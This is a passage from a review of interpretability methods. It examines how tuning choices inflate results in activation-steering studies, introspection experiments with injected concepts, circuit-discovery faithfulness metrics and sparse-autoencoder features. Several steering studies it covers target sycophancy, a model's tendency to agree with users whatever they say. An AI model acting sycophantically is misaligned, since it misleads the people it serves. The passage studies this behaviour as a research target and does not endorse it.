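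Riedler and colleagues wanted to steer models that answer questions about images. If a picture shows several men and the question is "What is the man holding?", such models tend to pick one man and answer. The steering was meant to make them ask which man the user meant, or answer for each. The team used two datasets, each with 300 development examples and a separate test set of 600. At every layer they compared strengths of +1 and −1, averaged the difference over three models and both datasets, and chose layers 20 to 24. Each dataset on its own led to the same layers. They then tuned 72 strengths, one for each combination of model, dataset, type of vector, number of steered layers and prompting condition, with eight candidates for each.

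None of this selection used the test examples, so it biased only the development scores upward. The team did look across results to choose which vectors to cover in the main text, which includes only those that were "more consistently effective". The rest are in an appendix. The development sets contained only ambiguous questions, so the search favoured strengths that produced more clarifying questions, whether or not they were needed. On the test data, prompting and steering together handled 59.0% of inputs appropriately, because the models now asked for clarification even when the question was clear. The figure rose to 77.0% when a classifier chose the steering direction.

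Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tuned each vector's layer and strength on only five questions. They built vectors for 36 traits of writing style, such as rhyme, sarcasm and emoji use. For each trait, they tried two layers at strengths from 1 to 5, then refined the best strength in steps of 0.1, testing up to 20 distinct settings in all. They stopped early if a setting scored at least 90 out of 100 for the trait and the text was coherent. Traits that were harder to steer therefore got a longer search and more chances to score well by luck.

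Subbiah and colleagues then ranked the traits by how well they could steer them, using the same judge and the same kind of question as in the tuning. They call this a best case. When they applied the vectors to summaries and emails, many scores dropped, and they concluded that steering depends heavily on the task and the judge. Selection optimism may explain some of the drop, to the extent that the first scores came from the questions used for tuning. It can't be the whole explanation, since the scores for tweet style rose considerably. Scoring the chosen settings on new questions of the original kind would have shown how much of the drop came from the change of task.

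Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, took more care, but their tuning and test questions still overlapped. They tested whether ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge could reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whatever the user says. They took the layer from earlier work. To choose the strength, they split 300 questions in half, tuning on one half and testing on the other. They repeated the tuning on several random splits, chose the strength that won most often, and tested it on three splits. Because the splits were random, a test question in one could be a tuning question in another. By their own reconstruction, this happened to between 18 and 22 of the 150 questions in each test half, which left 85% to 88% unseen.

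Kelkar and colleagues have not measured the effect of the overlap. It is probably small, because they had only eight widely spaced strengths to choose from and most of the test questions were new. Their choice of which vectors to feature made more difference. They ran 11 real steering vectors and kept seven for the main analysis. Three of the seven were critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge), which averaged 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. The team moved two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, to an appendix because their best strengths had opposite signs on the two models. Including them lowers the Gemma average to about 59%. On Qwen, the tuned strengths pushed the model away from both roles, which counts against the idea that a critical persona makes a model less sycophantic. The team published the dropped results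 in full and lists the narrowing to seven vectors among its limitations.

Some studies use held-out data to choose only some of their settings. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, developed a method that removes from a steering vector the variation its concept shares with other concepts. They chose the method's own two settings, the number of dimensions to keep and the weight given to suppressing the other concepts, by majority vote in three-fold cross-validation. They then tried 11 strengths and took the one with the highest score. They state in an appendix that the strength is "therefore not itself cross-validated".

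Every method in their comparison had its strength chosen from a grid in the same way, so much of the optimism should cancel when methods are compared. Whether the remainder matters depends on the size of the lead. The new method beat all six steering baselines on each of four benchmarks with each of three models. On AxBench it led the next best by 48% to 70%, far more than a choice among 11 strengths could explain. On personality traits with Llama, it led by only 83.1 to 82.9, and with default values for its own two settings it scored 80.1, below the best baseline. At least one of the 12 wins could therefore easily reverse on new prompts.

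Picking the strength that scores best is sensible for someone who only wants to control a model, as long as nobody treats that score as an estimate of how well the method works.

### Filters for broken text

The teams also disagree about when steered text is too damaged to use.

| Study | What they measured | Settings they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Change in next-token predictions on ordinary instructions | Average KL divergence of 0.1 or less |
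| Subbiah and colleagues | Coherence, from 0 to 100, according to a judge | Average of 75 or more |
| Hundia and colleagues | Fluency, from 0 to 2, according to a judge | A score of at least 1 on more than 28 of 32 responses |
| Riedler and colleagues | Responses that repeat a run of four tokens eight or more times | No more than 5% of responses |
| Xenos and colleagues (traits and emotions) | Fluency and staying on task, from 0 to 100, according to a judge | Both above 85 |

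Up to a point, stronger steering produces more of the target behaviour and more damage. The selected strength is therefore often the largest one that passes the filter, so the choice of threshold largely determines the strength. Earlier work mostly used a coherence threshold of 50, and Subbiah and colleagues raised it to 75. Xenos and colleagues report results for other thresholds. Siu and colleagues also ran their methods with no filter, which gave the largest raw effects. No negative strength passed in one of Riedler and colleagues' conditions, so they used the least damaging one, which produced 6.3% broken responses.

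A filter's estimate of how many responses a setting breaks has sampling noise. Suppose a setting breaks 15% of responses. It should fail under Hundia and colleagues' rule, but on 32 responses it would pass about a quarter of the time. If a sweep contains several such borderline settings, at least one will probably pass. Because it will tend to steer strongly, it has a good chance of being selected. On new prompts, its effect on the target behaviour may stay about as large while the text is worse than the tuning data suggested. Hundia and colleagues found by inspection that most of their settings broke either very few responses or a large majority, which leaves few borderline cases. They did not formally test other thresholds.

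### Choosing a layer before steering anything

Hundia and colleagues tried to choose the layer from the examples used to build the vector, before steering the model at all.

They used an index called *d′* ("d-prime"), which Joschka Braun and colleagues had introduced to predict which datasets would yield effective steering vectors. It measures how cleanly the two kinds of example separate along the steering direction. At a given layer, let **v** be the steering vector and **μ** the point halfway between the average positive activation and the average negative one. Any activation **a** then has a position along the line between the two averages:

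κ(**a**) = 2 (**a** − **μ**) · **v** / ‖**v**‖²

The factor of 2 puts the positive average at +1 and the negative average at −1. The index is the distance between the averages, divided by the typical spread within each group:

*d′* = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √(½ [var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻)])

The numerator is always 2, so a spread of 0.65 gives a *d′* of about 3.1, and the groups hardly overlap. The researcher has already recorded these activations to build the vector, so they can compute *d′* for every layer without running the model again.

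Hundia and colleagues compared this with a full sweep of 22 layers and five strengths, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest *d′* takes five runs, and trying the top three layers takes 15. They tested five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, on three models. The table gives the median share of the full sweep's improvement that each shortcut recovered.

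| How they built and tested the vector | Highest *d′* | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answers | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, averaged over the whole response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, from the last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, from the last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Some individual results were much worse than the medians. In multiple choice, steering for hallucination on Gemma reached 76% with the top three layers and 96% with the full sweep. For free text on Llama, with the vector taken just before the response, the same behaviour scored 0.60 with the top three layers and 0.97 with the full sweep. Vectors from the last token of a response did worst. With those vectors on Qwen, the top three layers fell well short of the full sweep for three of the five behaviours. Good separation between two sets of recorded examples is evidence that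 a layer represents a difference, but it doesn't guarantee that adding the vector there will change what the model writes.

Ranking layers by *d′* helps avoid circularity because the ranking doesn't use the test outputs, so a fluke in the scores at layer 20 can't make that layer rank first. Hundia and colleagues still used validation data to choose the strength and to pick the final layer from the top three. If a researcher reported scores from the tuning data itself, choosing among five equally good settings instead of 110 would cut the expected optimism from about 2.5 standard errors to 1.2.

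On the test data, the full sweep's choice did at least as well as the choice from the top three in all 60 comparisons, and better in 34. Hundia and colleagues state that they made every choice on validation data, either 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 prompts for free text. With so few validation examples, the full sweep's choice should sometimes do worse on the test data, especially since several of the differences amount to only one or two questions. If test scores did influence any of the choices, the full sweep's results are somewhat too high, and the shortcut of choosing from the top three is better than it looks.

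### A large claim that depends on the setting

Lindsey's evidence that Claude models sometimes notice concepts injected into their activations shows how much the choice of layer and strength can matter. In Opus 4.1, the success rate peaked sharply at one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, while the model usually reported nothing at low strengths and became absorbed in the concept or produced garbled text at high ones.

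Lindsey compared nine Claude models, along with variants trained to avoid refusals, each at its own best layer and strength. A common setting would have been unfair because models differ in depth and activation size. But picking the best result from a sweep inflates the score of a model with many middling settings more than that of a model with a single clear peak. With 50 concepts, a success rate of 20% has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

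In 100 control trials without an injection, the production models made no false reports, so their true rate is probably below 3%. Some variants trained to avoid refusals often reported an injected thought when there was none, as did models trained only to predict text. To rank the models, Lindsey subtracted each one's false-positive rate from its success rate. Tuning could raise only the success rate, so the difference slightly overstates the models' performance.

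The definition of success affected which layers and strengths scored well. An answer had to be coherent, report a thought before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept. This excluded many injections at late layers, where the model mentioned the concept without recognising anything unusual, or recognised it only afterwards. It also makes lucky guesses rare, because a model that always reports a thought would still have to name the right concept. With a reworded prompt, Opus 4.1 succeeded in 18% of 50 trials, close to its original rate of about 20%. This mainly tested the wording rather than the choice of layer, but it gives no sign that the original rate was greatly inflated.

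Lindsey's other main control tests whether injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, and the rate of yes answers did not rise. Lindsey also injected random vectors as a control. The model reported a thought in 9 of 100 of these trials, and only when the random vectors were much larger than the concept vectors.

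In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues gave the open model OLMo 3 nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the activations on one of them while the model read the list. They then asked which sentence they had altered, rather than a yes-or-no question, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they tested five injection layers and five strengths. They drew three sets of passages with different random seeds, chose the best layer and strength on two sets and scored that choice on the third, rotating so that each set was the test set once.

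At a strength of 4, the finished base model picked the right sentence in 37.7% of trials with injection at layer 6 and 89.6% with injection at layer 0. The layer 6 figure stayed between 35.8% and 41.1% across the three sets of passages, so the gap is much too wide to be noise. A researcher who had fixed layer 6 in advance would have had an unbiased estimate for that layer but would have badly underestimated the model. Fixing the layer in advance avoids inflating the result, but it can hide an ability that a sweep would have found.

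Rubin and colleagues disclose that they chose the main setting after looking at the sweep. This does not change the 89.6%. Every rotation picked layer 0 and strength 4, so the average of the three held-out scores equals the average at that fixed setting. The held-out passages were not entirely new, since all three sets drew on the same 100 sentences and 19 concepts. The team also warns that the data behind each held-out score helped select the settings for the other two, so the error bars do not describe three independent experiments.

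Choosing the setting on the finished model matters more for their account of training. After 8.4 billion tokens, a linear probe on the activations identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. Both figures come from the setting that suited the finished model's answers, and an early copy of the model might have answered better with a different injection. The team therefore also published curves with separate settings for the probe and the answers, chosen on two sets of passages and scored on the third.

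Those objections concern selection, and new data can settle them. Most criticism of this line of work concerns what a success means. According to Rubin and colleagues, Ely Hahami and co-authors found that injections can bias a model towards answering yes, at least in their experiments. Shashwat Singh and co-authors showed that a model can solve some introspection tasks by using cues in the input or by detecting that something is wrong in general. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports that models can notice a disturbance without reliably identifying it. Zilu Tang and co-authors found that accurate reports may rest on a signal that merely correlates with the one the model is supposed to report.

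Rubin and colleagues also object that the location of an injection is very easy to detect. Even in an untrained network, a linear probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels. A model might learn to use this trace without having any wider access to its own computation. It could then score 89.6% on any number of new passages and still be unable to explain how it reached an ordinary answer.

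## How far do circuit findings depend on thresholds, metrics and other analysis choices?

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. Any subset of the connections could be a circuit, so there are far more candidates to search than the dozens or hundreds of settings in a steering sweep, and algorithms now do much of the searching.

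### How an algorithm finds a circuit

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and in 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for it they had worked out by hand.

An automated search starts with pairs of prompts, each consisting of an ordinary prompt and a corrupted version that lacks the clue, for instance because it contains three different names. The researcher then describes the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects each component to every later one that reads its output. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, which gives 32,491 edges if each head's three inputs are counted separately.

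The algorithm gives every edge a score. In principle, this means running the model on the ordinary prompt, replacing the signal on one edge *e* with the signal from the corrupted prompt, and recording how far the output moves:

*S*(*e*) = *Y*(signal on *e* replaced) − *Y*(nothing replaced)

The metric *Y* is often the logit difference, here the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The researcher averages *S*(*e*) over all the prompts. An exact calculation needs separate runs for every edge and every prompt, so most studies approximate it. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the signal by the gradient of the metric, and a refinement called EAP-IG averages that gradient over several points between the two prompts. An older algorithm, ACDC, instead removes edges one at a time and discards an edge if the output changes by less than a threshold τ.

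With EAP and its relatives, the researcher keeps the edges with the largest scores in either direction, using a cut-off or a fixed number of edges. To test the resulting circuit, they run the model with corrupted signals on every edge outside it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give the usual definition of faithfulness:

Φ = [*M*_circuit(ordinary) − *M*(corrupted)] / [*M*_model(ordinary) − *M*(corrupted)]

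*M* is the metric evaluated on the prompt in brackets. Φ is 1 when the circuit moves the metric as far as the whole model does, and 0 when the circuit doesn't move it at all.

An edge's score measures the damage from replacing that edge, and faithfulness (Φ) depends on the damage from replacing all the edges that the algorithm rejected. Keeping the highest-scoring edges is therefore an attempt to maximise the faithfulness that the researcher will later report. Trying several thresholds and keeping the most faithful circuit adds another round of selection. If the researcher uses the same prompts to score edges, choose the threshold and measure faithfulness, this selection biases the reported faithfulness upward.

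Some recent work separates the prompts used to find or tune circuits from those used to evaluate them. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, has separate settings for the number of discovery and evaluation examples, each 256 by default, and repeats discovery on three resamples of the data. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared 11 values of the threshold τ on validation data, then scored their circuits on 225 test examples not used in that choice. Neighbouring thresholds produced circuits two to three times larger or smaller, but changed the main result by at most 5.5 percentage points.

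Testing a circuit on separate prompts guards only against overfitting to the prompts used to find it. The test still uses the metric and type of ablation that shaped the circuit. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, warns that a highly faithful circuit may be an artefact of the reward used to find it. The method therefore also checks whether the circuit contains the components that earlier researchers identified by hand, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size performs equally well.

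Optimising an approximate score doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 17 of 59 circuits found with edge attribution patching (EAP) had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the kind of data used to find them. Four scored no better than a model with everything ablated.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how much a faithfulness score depends on the test. They listed six choices behind every ablation: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to put in place of the original activation, which token positions to change, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no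 two had made all six choices the same way.

Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2's logit difference. They ablated nodes by replacing their outputs with averages, and they treated token positions separately. Under other reasonable combinations of these choices, the same circuit scored above 100% or below 0%. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score, while replacing the averages with activations from a corrupted prompt lowered it. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which specified edges at particular positions, had a median score well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole model did.

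Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher figures, with a few individual prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues explain that faithfulness has the full model's effect in the denominator, so it can become extremely large on prompts where that effect is small, even if nothing is wrong with the circuit.

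Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar problem in how studies decide what a circuit contains. A discovery algorithm may select one outgoing edge from a head, but many evaluations then leave all of that head's outgoing edges intact. When the researchers tested a small core of edges this way, its accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when only the selected edges were kept, a gap that new prompts would not remove. The 85-point difference came from the largest of their five models.

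Two analyses can give a circuit different scores without either being wrong, though. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers that a compiler had built from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. In one that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's, a certain edge carries only the position of each character. A corrupted text has the same positions, so replacing the edge's signal with the one from that text changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary. Setting the signal to zero erases the position, and the edge becomes essential. Three discovery algorithms recovered the correct circuit perfectly once the researchers defined it using the same ablation as the search. The two ablations test different things, and someone who reads only that a circuit is "87% faithful" can't tell which one the researchers used.

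### How much circuits change with the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much edge scores vary between prompts in GPT-2 small. When they calculated each edge's effect exactly, it typically varied by about half its average size. With the EAP approximation, the variation often exceeded the average. An edge near the cut-off can therefore move in or out of the circuit when the prompts change.

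They measured the consequences with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no shared edges. They made 100 resampled versions of each dataset and repeated the entire search on each version. The average index across three models and three tasks was 0.561. They tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

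New datasets from the same general source gave a higher overlap of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. The ordering is odd, because a new dataset has its own sampling noise. The averages also aren't strictly comparable, because the team did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks.

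They also held the data fixed and changed the method. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct must complete a phrase with a later year, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so faithfulness gave no reason to prefer either. The overlap was low partly because the circuits differed in size. Even if the 28-edge circuit had contained all 10 edges of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 0.36. Overlaps were also low on indirect object identification, but every circuit there disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so those results are little evidence about the stability of faithful circuits.

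Better scoring can remove some of this noise. EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient by the total change in a signal. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step, which follows the signal's actual path. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. Their circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness.

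Other variation between circuits seems to come from the model itself. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement, and the circuits formed two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. A circuit based on scores averaged across prompts therefore depends on how many prompts of each template the researcher included.

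### 15,840 ways to explain one behaviour

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that each was partly right and that the two could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

Psychologists use multiverse analysis to measure how much a result depends on analysis choices. They run every defensible combination of choices and report the full spread of results. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied this method to circuits. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same explanation.

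The model was GPT-2 small and the task indirect object identification. Mahale listed seven kinds of choice, took every option from a published implementation, and registered the plan before the main run:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to score edges | 7 |
| Type of ablation | 7 |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 4, for the five ablations that use them |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
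| Threshold | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which decides the prompts sampled | 5 |

Five of the seven ablations use corrupted prompts, which can come from any of four sources, and the other two need none, so there are 22 combinations of ablation and source. Multiplying by the remaining options gives 18,480 settings. One of the seven objectives crashed every time because of an error in the software library. Mahale didn't fix the error because the library was the instrument under test, so 15,840 settings remained.

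For each of them, a rule based on the metric and threshold set the size of the circuit, from 10 to 10,000 edges. In 8,279 cases, no circuit satisfied the rule. In the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short statement of where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two different settings, picked at random, lead to different statements:

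*F* = 1 − Σ *n_c*(*n_c* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

*N* is the number of settings, and *n_c* is the number that led to statement *c*. If five of ten settings point to early layers and five to late ones, 40 of the 90 ordered pairs of settings agree, so the flip rate is 56%. With nine equally common statements and a large number of settings, the flip rate would be about 89%.

Mahale found nine statements and a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of settings, and "late layers, sparse" accounted for 28.5%. Mahale had required a single statement to account for at least 80% of settings for the evidence to be fit to file, even at the most lenient of three standards.

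Mahale then asked how much the analysts would agree if they settled some of the choices beforehand.

| What the two settings have in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Objective | 70.2% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with only the layers compared | 27.1% |

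Having both analysts use the same metric reduced their disagreement more than matching any other single choice, but most of the disagreement remained. Giving them the same sample of prompts barely reduced it.

Circuit size matters most, although no analyst in this design chooses it directly, and it changes what the headline figure means. The rule picked either the smallest or the largest size in 60% of the surviving settings. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the model's edges, led to the statement "early layers, distributed", and they make up two-thirds of that group. Mahale says that the two most common statements contradict each other, and they do if both are meant to say where the model does the task. But both could be accurate descriptions of different things, because a model's ten strongest edges could lie in late layers and still be part of a large circuit that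 lies mostly in early ones.

Size affects the overlap between circuits in the same way. The median pair shared only 4% of its edges, but a low overlap can reflect a difference in size rather than disagreement. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of 0.1%, and about 18% of all pairs combined those two sizes.

The figure of about 27% is therefore fairer than 73%, and it is still above the 20% limit that Mahale set before the run. It averages results that varied widely with circuit size. The largest circuits, with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, never disagreed with others of their size, but at every size from 10 to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. Researchers usually want a circuit small enough to understand, and the statement was unreliable at those sizes.

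Discovered circuits were still more consistent than random ones. With size held fixed, the flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random circuits of matching sizes. Without adjusting for size, the random circuits appeared more consistent, because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the model and always produces the same statement. Mahale reports both comparisons and warns against the unadjusted one.

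The study is also limited to one small model and one task, and a planned repeat on a second model had not yet been run. The rule discarded 52% of the settings, but very unevenly. It rejected almost none of those that used comprehensiveness, a metric of the damage from removing the circuit, and 78% of those that used sufficiency, a metric of what the circuit can do alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for just over half of the remaining settings instead of the intended quarter. The library also lacks some defensible methods. Adding them could lower the flip rate if they mostly agreed with the most common statement, so their absence doesn't support Mahale's view that the rate is a lower bound.

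The analysis also gives every combination equal weight. Each option has appeared in published software, but researchers may never use some of the combinations, and two laboratories that follow the same conventions might agree much more often. Mahale measured how much freedom analysts have to choose settings that give the result they want. An analyst who expected to find the behaviour in late layers could get that answer from 44% of the surviving settings, and one who expected early layers could get it from 48%. The study doesn't show that anyone has chosen settings for that reason.

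### Different circuits, same computation?

Differences in edges between two circuits may not matter if the circuits do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue this using a copying task, in which the model reads a string of unrelated words, sees the opening words again, and has to supply the word that came next the first time. They made versions of the task with rarer and more common words, then ran ACDC three times on each version for five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

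The circuits were less specialised by word frequency than their sizes and overlaps suggested. Circuits for rare words were larger in four of the five models, and circuits for words of similar frequency overlapped slightly more than others. But edges found only in one frequency band's circuit helped with the other bands 81% to 97% as much as with their own. In the largest model, three circuits for the same band shared only 21% to 27% of their edges, yet a circuit from one sample of words worked just as well on another. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five versions were enough to reach 99% of the full circuits' performance.

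The tests could also detect real specialisation. The team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. They then ran the same procedure on these models and found differences in both the edges and their functions. The apparent specialisation in the copying task was probably a side effect of the pruning, which has to choose between interchangeable edges.

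Mahale anticipated this objection and checked whether circuits from different settings got the same examples right. They agreed on 60.3% of examples. To allow for agreement by chance, Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two circuits agree no more than their accuracies would predict and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The value was 0.015. The circuits were right about equally often but on different examples, so Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable.

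The near-zero kappa supports the reply less than it appears to. At the least accurate circuit size, the circuits were right on 51% of examples, about what guessing would achieve if the choice were between the two names. Two circuits that can't do the task will fail on different examples. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples. For these circuits, a kappa near zero means that their few errors rarely coincided, which is compatible with a shared mechanism and some noise.

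The same correction weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' arguments. They report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. But those circuits had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, so they would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Their case depends on the other evidence, especially the finding that edges from one circuit improve performance on every kind of input.

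The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and, for their main results, kept the algorithm and the ablation fixed. When they switched from ACDC to EAP-IG at the same circuit size, accuracy in the four larger models fell to between 2% and 15%. Their results are good evidence that many of the edges that differ between samples are interchangeable, but not that circuits from different methods are. Researchers could still reasonably trust a broad claim, such as that induction heads do the copying, which held across the bands, while treating any particular list of edges as one of many.

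### When the more faithful circuit behaves worse

All these methods rely on the assumption that a higher faithfulness score identifies a better circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on circuits of equal size. They used four tasks, including indirect object identification, in ordinary language models and ten tasks in small models built to contain a known mechanism.

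They kept three sets of prompts apart. The discovery algorithms worked on one set. On 100 validation prompts, the team calculated each circuit's faithfulness *F*, using the KL divergence between its output and the full model's, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. On 100 test prompts, they measured its behaviour *Q*, which for most tasks is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. For *Q*, they always filled the edges outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, a method called resampling. Faithfulness misranks a pair of circuits, B and W, when

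*Q*(B) > *Q*(W) but *F*(W) > *F*(B)

They first swapped edges or heads in and out of known circuits, without using a discovery algorithm. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 4% to 8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks. They then ran four discovery algorithms with 30 random seeds on every task. The table gives the results for pairs of discovered circuits on the language-model tasks, with the average loss in *Q* among misranked pairs in brackets. Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

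| Algorithm | Misranked, faithfulness measured by resampling | Misranked, faithfulness measured by zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 44.1% (4.1 points) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1 points) | 37.6% (1.4 points) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9 points) | 39.9% (1.4 points) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0 points) | 42.9% (11.8 points) |

Two other metrics, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, produced similar rates under resampling.

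Most of the reversals under resampling were small, with a median loss of 0.67 percentage points and only 36 of 959 reaching 5 points. Geng and colleagues tested each circuit three times on each of the 100 prompts, with signals from different sources, so on most tasks a loss of 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Many discovered circuits were also nearly perfect, so their scores differed little. Some of the misranking must be ordinary noise in one measurement or the other. The two measures can also legitimately disagree, because a small shift in probabilities may change the top answer while a large one may not.

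Results were worse with zero ablation, where 506 of 2,192 reversals among discovered circuits on the language-model tasks involved a loss of at least 5 points. However, the test of behaviour always used resampling, so circuits selected with zero ablation were tested with a different ablation. The compiled transformers showed that the best circuit for one ablation need not be best for another. A researcher who selects a circuit with zero ablation and then describes it as a general account of the behaviour still runs the same practical risk.

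Geng and colleagues think that misranking happens partly because ablation changes the conditions in which a circuit operates. The remaining components receive unfamiliar inputs, and one circuit may perform better than another on those inputs without describing the normal model any better. To test this, the team took 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least 0.5 points, in which the reversal also appeared on the test prompts. For each pair, they tried up to 50 ways of restoring some of the original signals outside the circuits, looking for one that would put the pair in the right order. They then checked the successful restorations on the test prompts. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one restoration worked on both sets of prompts.

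Choosing restorations by their results on the validation prompts could overstate how well they worked, and the test prompts showed that it sometimes did. When Geng and colleagues restored only 5% of the groups of signals, they found a restoration that worked on the validation prompts for 72 pairs, but one also worked on the test prompts for only 60 of those pairs. When they restored 80%, all 92 successes on the validation prompts were repeated on the test prompts. Restored signals may also give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself, so the team offers the procedure as a diagnosis and not as a better way to score circuits.

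Their *Q* is also limited because a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. It is still a fair minimum test, and a circuit chosen for the highest faithfulness sometimes fails it even when the researcher has kept every set of prompts separate.

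## What goes wrong when sparse-autoencoder features are picked by their effects?

An attention head can do several unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of heads may be hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore intervene on the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), hoping that each feature stands for one concept. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, and some common ways of choosing among them rely on the same effect that the researchers later report.

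### From an activation to a few features

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation **x** into a longer list **a** of numbers that are never negative, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of **x** from that list:

**a** = σ(W_enc **x** + b_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **a** + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the numbers to zero. Each remaining number is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Steering with a feature adds a multiple of this direction to **x**, and ablating the feature sets its activation to zero. The SAE is trained to reconstruct **x** accurately with few active features. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

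Researchers choose an SAE's dictionary size (the total number of features) and its sparsity level (*k* or L0, the number of features active at once), and neither has an obviously correct value. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that if L0 is too low, the SAE blends correlated features, so steering with one SAE feature pushes several concepts at once. It recommends using downstream tests to help choose L0. That is sensible, but it gives researchers another setting they can tune on the result they report.

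Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, measured how much these choices matter. The model, AION-1, estimates the properties of galaxies from images and from a map of where survey software detected an object. Shifting the map by 25 pixels sharply lowers the brightness estimate, even though the image stays the same. Kendiukhov trained 15 SAEs with 2,048 to 32,768 features and sparsity levels of 16, 32 or 64, and built a steering vector from each to restore the estimate. The vectors recovered between 26.0% and 74.7% of the lost brightness. A vector computed as the difference between average activations recovered 64.3% and outperformed 13 of the 15 SAE vectors, while a random vector recovered 13.4%.

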